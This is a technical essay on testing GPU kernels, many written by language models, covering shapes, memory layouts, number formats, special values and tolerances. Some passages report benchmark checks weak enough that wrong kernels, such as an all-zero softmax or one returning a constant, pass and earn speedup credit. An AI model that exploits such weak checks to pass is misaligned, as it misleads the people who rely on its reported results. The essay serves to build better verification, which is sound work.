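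It is better to mix sizes within each test, starting from an ordinary shape and changing one dimension at a time. With three dimensions and ten candidate sizes each, trying every combination takes 1,000 tests, while changing one dimension at a time takes 28. For attention, the starting shape might have 128 queries, 256 keys and D = 64. The test with one query would then keep D at 64, where the missing division is visible. A few extra tests with several small dimensions at once would cover faults that appear only when those dimensions are small together.

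### Shape bugs that nobody seeded

More recent evidence comes from bugs that models made on their own. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Omokage*, asked 28 models to convert 30 C programs to CUDA. They then looked for failures in kernels that had already passed a hidden check, and reproduced 56 of 77 suspected bugs by running the code. Several of the failures occurred at sizes that a boundary list would include:

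- Four kernels launched zero blocks at very small sizes, such as a dimension of 1 or 2.
- A kernel by DeepSeek-V4-Flash returned wrong values once a dimension reached 257, one more than a power of two.
- A matrix factorization by Kimi K3 was wrong at sizes 6,469, 8,191 and 16,381, all of which are primes.

Other kernels exceeded the GPU's limit on the number of blocks when one dimension was very large, from about 70,000 to several million. Zhang, Wu and colleagues did not fail those kernels, because the benchmark was not designed for such sizes. The same behavior would be a bug if the kernel's contract allowed them.

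Standard lists of shapes can still miss faults that depend on how a particular kernel splits its work. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) found one in cuBLASLt, NVIDIA's matrix multiplication library. When K = 8,648, the kernel works through K in steps of 64, which gives 135 full steps and 8 elements left over. The library divides the steps among nine blocks. Because 135 divides evenly by nine, each block takes 15 full steps and none handles the last eight elements.

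The test that revealed this used matrices of ones, so each output should equal K. A result of 8,640 when K is 8,648 shows that eight terms are missing. On one GPU and library version, 1,062 of 496,906 random shapes failed to match the reference exactly, and 1,059 of those fit the pattern. At that rate, a test of 100 random shapes would have about a 19% chance of triggering the fault. Testing only primes and neighbors of powers of two might never trigger it, because 8,648 is neither prime nor next to a power of two.

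A tester who knows the kernel's step size and number of splits can construct suspicious sizes directly, by choosing a K that gives every block the same number of full steps and leaves a small remainder. Here, K = 8,648 = 64 × 9 × 15 + 8. The test has to run on the hardware and library version that will run the kernel, because an older version of cuBLASLt handled this K correctly on the same GPU. PyTorch's ordinary matrix multiplication does not reach the faulty code on its own.

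### Strides, slices and offsets

A kernel that is correct for every shape can still fail when the same numbers are arranged differently in memory. *A Study of Data-Path Bugs in PyTorch* (Rongon, Cao and Zhang) analyzed bugs that developers had fixed in the parts of PyTorch that store and load data. Non-contiguous tensors accounted for 30.2% of the memory bugs and caused both crashes and silently wrong results.

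For a matrix with strides (s₀, s₁), entry (i, j) is at position

offset + i·s₀ + j·s₁

where the offset is the position of the tensor's first element within its block of memory. Slicing a tensor usually changes only these numbers. As the PyTorch developer ezyang (2019) explains, taking one row with `tensor[1, :]` returns a view of the existing data and creates no new tensor data.

Suppose a contiguous 3 by 4 matrix holds the numbers 0 to 11 in order. The table shows several views of it, with rows and columns numbered from 0. For each view, the table also shows what a kernel reads if it starts at the right element but assumes the rest are contiguous.

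| View | Strides | Offset | Correct first two rows | Rows the kernel reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transpose | (1, 4) | 0 | (0, 4, 8), (1, 5, 9) | (0, 1, 2), (3, 4, 5) |
| Columns 1 and 2 | (4, 1) | 1 | (1, 2), (5, 6) | (1, 2), (3, 4) |
| Columns 0 and 2 | (4, 2) | 0 | (0, 2), (4, 6) | (0, 1), (2, 3) |
| Rows 1 and 2 | (4, 1) | 4 | (4, 5, 6, 7), (8, 9, 10, 11) | The same |
| Row 0, broadcast to three rows | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1, 2, 3), (0, 1, 2, 3) | (0, 1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6, 7) |

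In the second view, the kernel gets the first row right and the second wrong, so a test with only one row would miss the bug. The last view has a stride of 0, which makes all three rows use the same four numbers. PyTorch creates such views when it broadcasts a small tensor to match a larger one. If the memory held only those four numbers, the kernel would read past the end.

The view of rows 1 and 2 is contiguous, but it still tests whether a kernel handles the offset. A kernel that ignores it would read the numbers 0 to 7 instead of 4 to 11. The PyTorch fixes for Apple GPUs include a real case, where the code checked whether a tensor was a view to decide whether to handle an offset. One operator could produce a contiguous tensor with an offset of 12 that did not count as a view, so the code missed the offset.

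Offsets can also break wide loads. A GPU instruction that loads four fp32 numbers at once needs an address divisible by 16. A new PyTorch tensor starts at such an address, but a slice that starts one element later does not, so the load fails. Tests that use only new tensors would never trigger this error.

A suite should therefore test more than one slice. In *Incorrect mean of slice of tensor on MPS*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user posted the row means of three 2 by 2 slices. The first and third slices' means were right. The second slice had rows (0.1767, 0.2295) and (0.4399, 0.8822), whose means are about 0.203 and 0.661, but PyTorch returned 0.4453 and 0.2031, putting the first row's correct mean in the second position.

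### Output layouts and shared memory

Output tensors can have unusual strides too. Simon (2025), in *the bug that taught me more about PyTorch*, describes training a small network on a Mac and finding that half its weights never changed. The code had created those weights by transposing another matrix, and the optimizer's internal tensors had the same non-contiguous layout. Two PyTorch operations for Apple GPUs computed the right updates in a temporary buffer but never copied them to the output tensor, and raised no error. PyTorch 2.4 fixed both operations. A test that always gave them a new contiguous output would have missed the bug.

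If a kernel accepts an output tensor from the caller, the suite should try transposed and sliced outputs. It should also check that the kernel does not change the memory between the elements of a sliced output.

Two tensors can also share memory (aliasing). Passing the same tensor as both inputs to an addition is harmless if the kernel only reads them, but the kernel can give wrong results if its output overlaps an input. Suppose a kernel adds neighboring numbers, so that (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (3, 5, 7), and writes the results over its input. If the second thread writes 5 before the first thread reads its second number, the first thread computes 1 + 5 = 6 instead of 3. The threads may run in a different order next time and give the right answer.

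The contract should specify whether inputs and outputs may overlap. If a kernel must leave its inputs unchanged, the test can compare them with saved copies after the call. The test should also keep one output, call the kernel again, and check that the first output has not changed. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* describes a matrix multiplication with a recorded speedup of 4.04 that returned the same memory on every call, so a second call would overwrite the first result.

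### Which suites test layouts

Layout tests are much less common than shape tests. Sarkar's generator varies strides, but the Python client that passes the tensors to the kernels makes them all contiguous, so neither of Sarkar's studies tested layouts. The twelve gates of *A Contract-Grade Verifier* include new shapes and reused output memory but not input strides. Veit's taxonomy has no category for strides, and none of *AutoKernel*'s five test stages is devoted to them.

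PyTorch has the most direct test of memory layout, which its developers keep separate from the OpInfo sample inputs. PyTorch's *Adds reference vs. noncontiguous OpInfo test* describes running each operator on a contiguous input and on a non-contiguous version with the same values, then comparing the outputs and the gradients that training would use. Meta PyTorch's description of BackendBench does not mention a stride test. FastKernels, described earlier, recorded the strides of calls in real programs, so it can cover the layouts those programs used.

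Anyone can add a similar comparison to an existing suite:

1. Create a contiguous input and run the kernel on it.
2. Copy the same values into a tensor with the same shape but transposed strides.
3. Copy them again into every other column of a larger tensor, starting at column 1, and fill the unused columns with NaN.
4. Run the kernel on both copies and compare the results with the first output.

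The third step tests strides and offsets together, and the NaN values make it obvious when a kernel reads the gaps. The test must still compare the original output with the reference, because a kernel could be wrong in the same way for every layout. Broadcast inputs need their own test, since their rows must contain identical values.

A kernel does not have to support all these layouts. *CuTeGen* (2026), another kernel generator, gives its model two options when inputs may be non-contiguous. The kernel can explicitly require contiguous inputs, or it can keep a fast path for them and add a slower one that uses the strides. The first option fits a contract that excludes other layouts, and the test should then confirm that the kernel raises an error for a transposed input. Under the softmax contract, which allows any valid strides, the same error would be a failure.

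## Choosing number formats and input values

A kernel can pass at every shape and layout but still fail on particular input values. For example, a softmax kernel that skips subtracting the row's largest element works until an input exceeds about 88, when e^x becomes too large for fp32. Standard normal inputs almost never exceed 6, so a test that draws only from that distribution misses the bug at any shape.

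### What each format exposes

A floating-point format divides its bits between an exponent, which sets the range, and a fraction, which sets the precision. According to *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026), current kernels use fp32 for running totals and row statistics, fp16 and bf16 for weights and activations, and fp8 for gradients and the inputs to matrix multiplications. The two fp8 variants are named for their numbers of exponent and fraction bits.

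| Format | Largest finite number | Smallest normal number | Gap between 1 and the next number | Every whole number exact up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.00000012 | 16,777,216 |
| bf16 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.0078 | 256 |
| fp16 | 65,504 | 0.000061 | 0.00098 | 2,048 |
| fp8 E4M3 | 448 | 0.016 | 0.125 | 16 |
| fp8 E5M2 | 57,344 | 0.000061 | 0.25 | 8 |

Testing in fp16 exposes overflow and underflow. Suppose a normalization kernel squares its inputs in fp16. The square of 300 is 90,000, which exceeds the fp16 limit and becomes infinity, and dividing by infinity makes the output 0. The square of 0.0001 is too small for fp16, so it becomes 0. A bf16 test would miss both faults because bf16 has enough range to hold these squares, but it can expose lost precision. For example, adding 1 to a bf16 total of 256 leaves it at 256.

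An fp32 test can reveal a kernel that internally computes in a smaller format. For example, an input of 70,000 becomes infinity in fp16, and 1.003 rounds to 1 in bf16.

Most fp8 kernels use a scale. They divide a tensor by a constant so that its largest value fits, convert it to fp8, and multiply the result by the same constant at the end. A test should use a scale other than 1 so that it can catch a kernel that omits the final multiplication. It should also include a value above the format's limit. E4M3 has no infinity, so 1,000 becomes either 448 or NaN depending on the conversion, and the contract should specify which.

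### A running total that stops growing

fp16 can't represent odd integers above 2,048, so a running total in that format can get stuck. *Analysis and Detection of Stagnation in Floating-Point Summation* (2026) calls this stagnation, which happens when the sum grows so large that adding the next number doesn't change it. For example, if a kernel computes the mean of 4,096 ones by adding them one at a time in fp16 with the default round-to-nearest-even mode, the total stops at 2,048 and the mean comes out as 0.5 instead of 1.

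| Ones added | fp16 total | fp32 total |
|---|---|---|
| 2,047 | 2,047 | 2,047 |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| 2,049 | 2,048 | 2,049 |
| 4,096 | 2,048 | 4,096 |

A kernel that averages 4,096 ones by adding them one at a time to an fp16 total returns 0.5 instead of 1. Once the total reaches 2,048, the next exact sum is 2,049, which lies halfway between the two nearest fp16 numbers, 2,048 and 2,050. The rounding rule for ties picks 2,048, so the total stays there for every remaining step. fp16 can represent 4,096 exactly, so a kernel that keeps its total in fp32 could return the right sum even in an fp16 output.

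Random inputs hide this fault because the total of 4,096 standard normal values rarely moves more than a few hundred from zero. The total therefore never gets stuck, and the rounding error in the mean is far below a tolerance of 0.01. Short rows hide the fault too. In the calibration runs of *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, the error from an fp16 total exceeded the test's limit only when the sum had at least 2,048 elements.

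The row of ones can also miss an fp16 total. Many parallel kernels add neighbors in pairs, then add the pair sums in pairs, and so on. With 4,096 ones, every partial sum is a power of two, which fp16 represents exactly, so a kernel with an fp16 total passes. That kernel fails on the row (2048, 1, −2048, 0). In fp16, the first pair rounds to 2,048, the second gives −2,048, and the result is 0, while an fp32 total gives 1.

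Veit recommends a related test, with inputs whose running total would overflow the input format but not the format declared for the total. For the row (40000, 40000, −40000, 0), an fp16 total reaches infinity and stays there, while an fp32 total gives 40000. Both tests depend on which numbers the kernel adds first, so a tester should try the inputs in several orders.

The numbers also must not be too large. For the row (10⁸, 1, −10⁸, 0), even an fp32 total gives 0 instead of 1, because the gap between fp32 numbers near 10⁸ is 8. A test that failed a kernel on that row would require more precision than an fp32 total can provide.

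### Ten families of input values

Existing suites use several of these tests. *AutoKernel* tests softmax on rows of large identical values, matrix multiplication on an extreme range of magnitudes, and normalization kernels on rows with almost no variance. Shah and Shrestha try zeros, 10⁶, 10⁻⁶ and subnormals. Shi's inputs include rows with a large common offset and tensors in which 1% of the channels are 20 times as large as the rest. The following list draws on these inputs, along with ties and special values.

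| Family | Example | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | A row of zeros | Division by zero |
| One repeated value | 4,096 ones | A stuck total or missing terms |
| Very large values | 10⁶, or 300 in fp16 | Overflow in a square or exponential |
| Very small values | 10⁻⁶ | Underflow in a square |
| Near-zero variance | A row of nearly equal numbers | A misplaced safety constant in a normalization |
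| Cancellation | (2048, 1, −2048, 0) | A total in too few bits, or an unstable formula |
| Ties | An input equal to a threshold | ≥ in place of >, or the wrong choice between equal values |
| Sparse outliers | One value in 1,000 multiplied by 50 | A poor quantization scale, or overflow in a few rows |
| Subnormals | 2⁻¹³⁰ in fp32 | Undeclared rounding to zero |
| Infinities and NaN | One NaN at a known position | A lost NaN, or one that spreads too far |

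Tests need several families of input values, because an input that reveals one fault may hide another. An all-zero matrix gives a product of zero even if the kernel mixes up its indices. A matrix of ones reveals missing terms but not swapped terms.

Random inputs can miss bugs that occur only when a value exactly equals a threshold. *Racer* (2026) found such a bug in a published kernel for hardshrink, a function that sets inputs near zero to zero. PyTorch keeps only inputs whose magnitude is greater than the threshold, 0.5 by default, but the kernel also keeps inputs whose magnitude equals it. A standard normal value rounded to fp32 equals 0.5 about once in 64 million draws. In fp16, which has far fewer numbers near 0.5, it happens about once in 7,800. A tester can cover this case reliably by including 0.5 and −0.5 in the input.

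Rounding functions have a similar trap. PyTorch rounds 2.5 to the nearest even number, 2, whereas CUDA's roundf returns 3.

The tests also work better when each family has its own tensor. If each element has a 5% chance of being NaN, only 0.6% of 100-element rows contain no NaNs. A softmax kernel must return NaN for all the other rows, so the test would barely check how the kernel handles ordinary numbers.

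### Two normalization bugs that random inputs hide

Normalization kernels divide each row by a measure of its size, and add a small constant ε so that they never divide by zero. RMSNorm, for example, computes

y = x / √(m + ε)

where m is the mean of the squares in the row. Suppose a kernel computes x / (√m + ε) instead, with ε = 10⁻⁶.

| Row | Correct output | Output with ε misplaced |
|---|---|---|
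| All 1 | 0.9999995 | 0.9999990 |
| All 0.001 | 0.707 | 0.999 |

On the first row, the difference is far too small to exceed any reasonable tolerance. On the second, m equals ε and the outputs differ by about 40%. In Shi's experiments, normal, heavy-tailed and outlier inputs did not expose the error in any of three kernels with a misplaced ε. Rows with m close to ε exposed it in the two from Liger-Kernel, a library of training kernels. If a kernel leaves out ε, a row of zeros gives 0/0, which is NaN, while the correct output is 0.

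LayerNorm subtracts the row's mean and divides by the square root of its variance plus ε. Some kernels save a pass over the data by computing the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This formula is mathematically correct, but it subtracts two nearly equal numbers when the mean is large. For example, the row (10000, 10001, 10002) has a variance of about 0.667 and a mean of 10,001, whose square is 100,020,001. If the kernel rounds each step to fp32, both terms become 100,020,000 and the computed variance is 0. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the first output is then −316 instead of −1.22.

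Standard normal rows have a mean near 0 and a variance near 1, so they expose neither bug, no matter how many you draw.

### Sparse outliers and quantized kernels

*KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes outliers in the correctness check for its 176 tasks. Each kernel has to pass in two modes. The first uses standard normal inputs, and the second does too, but each value has a 0.1% chance of being multiplied by 50. A million-element tensor therefore has about 1,000 outliers, some of which exceed 88, where e^x overflows in fp32.

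Six of the tasks involve quantization, which stores numbers in a few bits to save memory and time. In five, the kernel converts both weights and activations to 8 bits, and in the sixth it uses 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations. Quantization introduces errors too large for an ordinary tolerance, so Wang and colleagues apply three measures to the whole output and require it to pass them all.

| Measure | Threshold, depending on the task | What it measures |
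|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | At least 0.90 or 0.95 | Whether the outputs point in the same direction |
| Relative L1 error | At most 0.05 or 0.10 | The total error relative to the size of the reference |
| Root mean square error | At most 0.10 or 0.15 | The typical error, with extra weight on large ones |

Using several measures makes sense because one can catch an error that another misses. If a kernel omits a scale and doubles every output, the cosine similarity is still 1, a perfect score, but the relative L1 error is 100%, so the kernel fails. However, all three measures average over the output, so they can miss errors that affect only a small part of it. If the outputs have a typical magnitude of 1, a kernel that leaves 0.5% of them at zero would pass.

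Wang and colleagues tested five systems on the six tasks, and none of the 30 attempts succeeded. Only 10 passed the first stage, which requires a kernel to compile, run and implement the quantization in its own code rather than call a library function. All 10 gave wrong outputs. The researchers conclude that the models do not treat numerical precision as part of the task.

The thresholds may partly explain the zero result. Suppose the largest value in a tensor is an outlier of 127 and the kernel uses one scale for the whole tensor. An 8-bit integer goes up to 127, so the scale is 1 and the kernel rounds every value to a whole number, which turns about 38% of the ordinary values into 0. A correct kernel would still match a reference that quantizes in the same way, but it could fail against a full-precision reference. Wang and colleagues do not report running a known-correct kernel through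 these thresholds, so the zero result could reflect an unreasonable test as well as weak models.

The result also dates from May 2026. Two of the five systems ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, and the Claude model had a single attempt per task, so the result is weak evidence about newer models with tools and feedback. AutoKernel provides weak evidence of better performance. A user reported that one prompt produced a 4-bit matrix multiplication up to 2.15 times as fast as NVIDIA's CUTLASS library. But the report gives no accuracy figures, and its speeds are suspicious. The fastest is 2,898 trillion operations per second on an H100, which has no 4-bit floating-point units and an fp8 peak of 1,979 trillion for ordinary dense matrices. Either the report names the wrong chip or the kernel skipped some of the computation. Showing that a newer model can write these kernels would require an accuracy test that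 a known-correct kernel passes.

### Comparing NaN and infinity

A tolerance cannot compare NaN or infinity, because the difference between two NaNs, or between two equal infinities, is NaN. The check therefore has to deal with them first:

1. Confirm that the output has the right shape and dtype.
2. Confirm that NaN appears in exactly the same positions as in the reference.
3. Do the same for positive infinity and for negative infinity.
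4. Compare the remaining entries by tolerance.

Suppose the reference returns (NaN, ∞, 2) and the tolerance is 0.001.

| Kernel's output | Verdict |
|---|---|
| (NaN, ∞, 2.0001) | Pass |
| (0, ∞, 2) | Fail, because the NaN is missing |
| (NaN, −∞, 2) | Fail, because the infinity has the wrong sign |
| (NaN, 65504, 2) | Fail, because the infinity became a finite number |

Shah and Shrestha's verifier puts NaNs and infinities at known positions in the input, then applies this rule. A lost NaN was the most common fault in their audit of generated kernels.

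A softmax kernel must return all NaN for any row that contains a NaN, so a test that rejects every output containing NaN would fail every correct kernel. This mistake caused the false alarms in Sarkar's adversarial tests. PyTorch's `allclose` also rejects these correct outputs by default, because it treats two NaNs as different unless the caller sets `equal_nan=True`.

Other checks pass incorrect kernels. A program that fails a kernel only if its largest error exceeds the tolerance will pass it when that error is NaN, because the comparison is false. A program that copies the allclose formula literally also accepts any finite number where the reference is infinite, because the error and the allowed error are both infinite. PyTorch's own function guards against this.

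The exact rule works best when the tester put the special values in the input. If every input is finite and the reference still returns infinity, the reference may have overflowed. For example, an fp16 reference might overflow partway through a calculation whose true answer is 50,000, while a kernel that keeps its total in fp32 correctly returns 50,000. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) leaves the comparison unresolved whenever the reference is not finite. If the reference is finite and the kernel returns NaN or infinity, the kernel fails.

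Their rule avoids failing a kernel for being more accurate than its reference, but it doesn't test whether NaN spreads correctly. A suite can use both rules by applying the exact one to inputs with special values. For finite inputs, it can recompute a non-finite reference in higher precision and check whether the true answer fits the output format. It should avoid answers near the limit, since fp16 rounds 65,519 down to 65,504 and 65,521 up to infinity.

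The reference should also run on the same kind of chip as the kernel. Veit cites a study in which remainder and convolution operators returned infinity on AMD and Intel chips but NaN on NVIDIA chips for the same inputs.

### Subnormals

Subnormals are closer to zero than a format's smallest normal number, and they become less precise as they shrink. Some kernels replace them with zero, usually for speed, and CUDA's fast-math option does this for fp32. An ordinary comparison rarely detects this, because the difference between 2⁻¹³⁰ and 0 is far below any usual absolute tolerance. A test can detect it by multiplying the subnormal by a large number. For example, 2⁻¹³⁰ × 2¹²⁷ is 0.125 if the kernel keeps subnormals and 0 if it does not.

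Under Veit's rule that a kernel must declare its policy on subnormals, changing that policy between versions without declaring it is a violation. Shah and Shrestha test whether a kernel matches the reference, but they don't count subnormal mismatches as indisputable errors, because production kernels often flush subnormals on purpose. A reward shouldn't penalize these mismatches either, unless the prompt requires the kernel to preserve subnormals.

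### Formats the task never named

Sarkar points out that a benchmark that tests each operator in only one dtype cannot find overflow, underflow or inaccurate running totals in the others. However, adding dtypes without telling the kernel's author can make the results meaningless. Shah and Shrestha ran their verifier on 213 CUDA kernels from Sakana AI's archive, and every kernel failed, mostly because the kernels were designed only for fp32. They therefore set the precision failures aside when reporting the result. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by testing only the dtypes and values that a task's contract supports.

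As with shapes, the prompt should determine which dtypes to test. Testing every dtype that a PyTorch operator accepts is fair if the prompt asks for a full replacement, but not if it shows only fp32 inputs. Even when the prompt shows only fp32, a suite should at least report a kernel that accepts fp16 and silently returns wrong numbers, because such a kernel is more dangerous to later users than one that raises an error.

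A kernel with fp32 inputs and outputs can still convert everything to fp16 internally, which is faster but less accurate. If a task does not allow this, the prompt should include that rule, and the test can check for it with the inputs 70,000 and 1.003 from above.

The output's dtype also needs an exact check. Veit cites a max-pooling operator on Huawei's Ascend chip that returned positions as unsigned 8-bit integers instead of the declared type. That format can't hold values above 255, so a test that compares only values could still pass on a small image.

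## Comparing the output with the reference

A well-chosen input is useful only if the comparison can detect the error. KernelBench's comparison can accept wrong kernels and reject correct ones. Martínez and Sorensen proved that a kernel can pass the benchmark's softmax task by filling its output with zeros, and found that the benchmark rejects a correct textbook kernel for multiplying a matrix by a vector.

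### An all-zero softmax that passes

The task applies softmax to 4,096 rows, each with N = 393,216 values drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The proof takes three steps:

1. Every input x is between 0 and 1, so e^x is between 1 and e.
2. The total of each row is therefore at least N.
3. Each output is e^x divided by that total, so it is at most e/N, or about 7 × 10⁻⁶.

The absolute tolerance is 10⁻⁴, about 14 times the largest possible output, so a kernel that outputs all zeros passes. A kernel that wrote 0.0001 everywhere would also pass, even though each row would add up to 39 instead of 1.

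Martínez and Sorensen found three other wrong softmax kernels that passed:

- one with a missing barrier, the instruction that makes the threads of a block wait for each other before they read shared data
- one whose final loop skips half of the output positions
- one that stores every value one position too far to the right

On a smaller matrix, the second and third kernels had maximum errors of 0.00077 and 0.00065, so both would have failed at the same tolerance. Row length matters because the outputs in a row of N elements average 1/N, so at least one is 1/N or larger. An all-zero output therefore always fails when a row has fewer than about 10,000 elements.

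Changing the input values can also help if the change is big enough. Martínez and Sorensen suggest inputs between 0 and 10, but at the full row length the largest output would be about 10/N, or 0.000025, and zeros would still pass. Putting one large value in each row works better. If one element is 20 and the rest are between 0 and 1, the output for that element is about 0.999, so both the all-zero kernel and the shifted one fail. The large value should be in a different position in each row, so that some of them fall in the half that the second kernel skips.

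### Tasks with an uninformative check

Other tasks besides softmax have this problem. Agarwal and colleagues checked the first 60 tasks in KernelBench's Level 1, which covers single operations, and found four where a tensor of zeros can pass as correct output.

| Task | Largest correct output | Zeros pass at 0.0001 (fp32) | Zeros pass at 0.01 (bf16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.0000040 | Yes | Yes |
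| Frobenius normalization | 0.000040 | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum along a dimension | 0.0036 | No | Yes |
| L2 normalization | 0.0068 | No | Yes |

The team ran everything in bf16, so it dropped all four tasks and calculated its success rates over the other 56.

METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) had already reported a broader audit. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, removed 45 of the 250 tasks in KernelBench's first three levels. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains the benchmark, gives the number as 43. METR screened for outputs that all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, barely changed with the random seed, or were nearly uniform along some dimension.

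Some of these tasks reduce to a constant. For example, the N elements of a softmax row add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/N. A kernel that returns 1/N without reading its input is correct for every finite row, but its speedup is no evidence that the model can optimize softmax. Another of METR's examples is relu(x − 2), which is 0 whenever x is below 2.

Other outputs become almost constant as the input grows. The mean of a million uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 is 0.5, give or take about 0.0003, so a kernel that always returns 0.5 passes at a tolerance of 0.01. METR repaired some tasks by varying the model's weights or the spread of the inputs, and warned that some of the remaining tasks were probably flawed too.

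A tester can find most of these problems before any model attempts the task, by running the check on a few fake outputs:

- all zeros
- the reference output's mean in every position
- the correct answer for a different random seed
- the input itself, if it has the right shape

If any of these passes, the task needs different inputs or a different tolerance. It also helps to record the ratio of the largest correct output to the tolerance. In one of 12 tasks that Agarwal and colleagues wrote themselves, this ratio was only 1.25. After they rescaled the inputs, the smallest ratio in the set was 38.9.

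### Correct kernels that fail

KernelBench's fourth task multiplies a matrix by a vector, and each output is a sum of 2²⁰ (about a million) products. Martínez and Sorensen ran a textbook kernel that adds the products one at a time in fp32. The check rejected the kernel, whose output differed from the reference by up to 53.5.

They then changed only the summation, switching to Kahan, or compensated, summation. The kernel stores the rounding error from each addition in a second variable and corrects for it in the next addition. The maximum difference fell to about 0.03. Compensated sums are nearly exact, so PyTorch's answer must have been close to the true one. The textbook kernel was less accurate, though its algorithm was still a valid way to multiply a matrix by a vector.

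The reported differences fit much larger outputs better than the outputs of order one that Martínez and Sorensen describe, for which a difference of 53.5 would be enormous. If the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the products average 1/4 and each output is about 262,000. Neighboring fp32 numbers just above that size are 0.03 apart, which matches the difference that remained after compensation. The textbook kernel would then have been off by 0.02%, when the tolerance allowed 0.01%.

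The same check rejected five matrix multiplications that a model had written in Triton. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, Triton's multiplication function uses the less precise TF32 mode for fp32 inputs by default, while PyTorch does not. The kernels needed tolerances between 0.00073 and 0.00092 to pass, so they failed at 0.0001 but would have passed at 0.001. All five passed the original check after a one-word setting forced full fp32 multiplication, which is considerably slower.

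Whether the TF32 kernels should fail depends on what the task requires. A tolerance of 0.0001 rules out TF32, while 0.001 allows a model to gain speed by giving up precision, so the prompt should specify whether TF32 is allowed.

Cancellation makes the right tolerance harder to choose. Suppose an output is the sum of two terms, 1,000 and −999. If the first term is off by 0.01%, the result is 1.1 instead of 1, an error of 10%. El arar, Filip and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, measure this sensitivity with a condition number:

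κ = Σ|aⱼxⱼ| / |Σ aⱼxⱼ|

κ is the sum of the terms' absolute values divided by the absolute value of their sum. Here κ is 1,999. In a product of two random matrices, some entries fall near zero by chance and have a very large κ, so even a good kernel can have a large relative error in those entries.

Developers often respond to false alarms by loosening the tolerance. Shi searched the histories of 11 kernel libraries and estimated that test changes loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One test in Liger-Kernel has an absolute tolerance of 10,000. A test in vLLM, a widely used system for running language models, missed a wrong memory offset that corrupted outputs, partly because it set both tolerances to 0.5 and partly because it compared only a small slice of the output.

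### A reference in fp64

The first remedy is a more accurate reference. Many tests run PyTorch in the same dtype as the kernel, so a bf16 kernel is compared with a bf16 answer that has rounding errors of its own. Shi gives an example from the gradient of RMSNorm:

| Program | Result |
|---|---|
| fp64 reference | 0.00146491 |
| Liger-Kernel's kernel | 0.00146484 |
| PyTorch in bf16 | 0.0018158 |

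The kernel's output is almost exactly right and PyTorch's result is 24% too high, yet the kernel fails a test that uses PyTorch as the reference. With PyTorch's default tolerances, such tests rejected 24% of the runs of correct Liger kernels.

An fp64 reference has to start from the same numbers as the kernel. The test should round the inputs to bf16 first, then convert them to fp64. Otherwise the measured error includes rounding that happened before the kernel ran. Randomly initialized weights must also match. Agarwal and colleagues once forgot to reset the random seed before creating the second model, and three correct convolution kernels appeared to be wrong by 140%.

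The main drawback of an fp64 reference is the time and memory it requires. For the softmax task, a single fp64 copy of the output takes about 13 GB. A test suite can reduce this overhead by computing each reference answer once and reusing it for every kernel.

If a kernel must reproduce an existing model's behavior, the reference should round where that model does instead of using fp64 throughout. Shi describes a Liger kernel that was more accurate than the Hugging Face code it replaced, because the Hugging Face code rounded a value to bf16 partway through. Liger's developers later added the same rounding to match it.

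### Tolerances fitted to correct kernels

Even with a better reference, testers must decide how much error to allow. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) sets a tolerance for each operator and dtype by running a known-correct kernel many times and recording the largest error in each run. The tolerance is 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those errors.

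The new tolerances were much tighter than the old hand-picked ones. For fp16 attention, the tolerance fell from 0.05 to 0.000023, a factor of 2,184. For fp32 matrix multiplication, it fell by a factor of 55. On the seeded bugs that had a matching correct kernel, the results were:

| | Hand-picked tolerance | Calibrated tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy runs caught | 1,805 of 2,467 (73.2%) | 2,034 of 2,467 (82.4%) |
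| Correct runs rejected | 0 of 1,882 | 20 of 1,882 (1.1%) |

Most of the gain came from the softmax tail bug, which often causes only a small error. In fp16, the tests caught 66% of the buggy runs of one softmax kernel, up from 28%. For a GELU kernel with a wrong constant, the share caught stayed at 96% because the error was already far above the old tolerance.

The 1.1% false alarm rate is probably too low, because Sarkar calibrated the tolerances on the same runs used to count the false alarms. Shi tried the same rule on kernels from Liger, Unsloth (another training library) and vLLM, setting the tolerances on some runs and testing them on later ones. With PyTorch as the reference, the rule rejected between 31% and 41% of correct runs. On normalization inputs with a variance or mean square near the safety constant ε, it rejected at least 90%. A fitted tolerance works only for inputs like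 those used to fit it, and a broad test suite deliberately includes unusual ones.

*MKEvolve* applies fitted tolerances to the intermediate results of a larger computation. For each stage, it runs a correct version 20 times and sets the tolerance to the largest error plus three standard deviations. Checking each stage helps because a later stage can shrink an error until it no longer shows in the final output. However, this method needs access to the intermediate tensors, which a kernel that fuses all the stages to save time does not expose.

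### Tolerances derived from rounding

The alternative is to calculate how much error rounding should cause. Every addition can introduce a small error. If all N errors pointed the same way, the total error would grow in proportion to N. In practice some round up and others round down, so they partly cancel, and the total usually grows with √N. Shah and Shrestha's *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* uses this to set the absolute tolerance for sums:

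atol ≈ 4 · ε · √N · scale

Here ε is the gap between 1 and the next number in the format (unlike the ε in a normalization), and scale reflects the size of the values. For a sum of N = 4,096 numbers in fp32:

1. √N is 64.
2. ε is 2⁻²³, or about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷.
3. 4 × 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ × 64 is about 3.1 × 10⁻⁵.

The test allows an error of 0.000031 with a scale of 1 and 0.0015 with a scale of 50. Shah and Shrestha checked the first threshold by measuring the errors of correct and wrong kernels. A correct kernel's error was about 110 times smaller than the threshold, and the smallest error from a wrong kernel was about 76 times larger.

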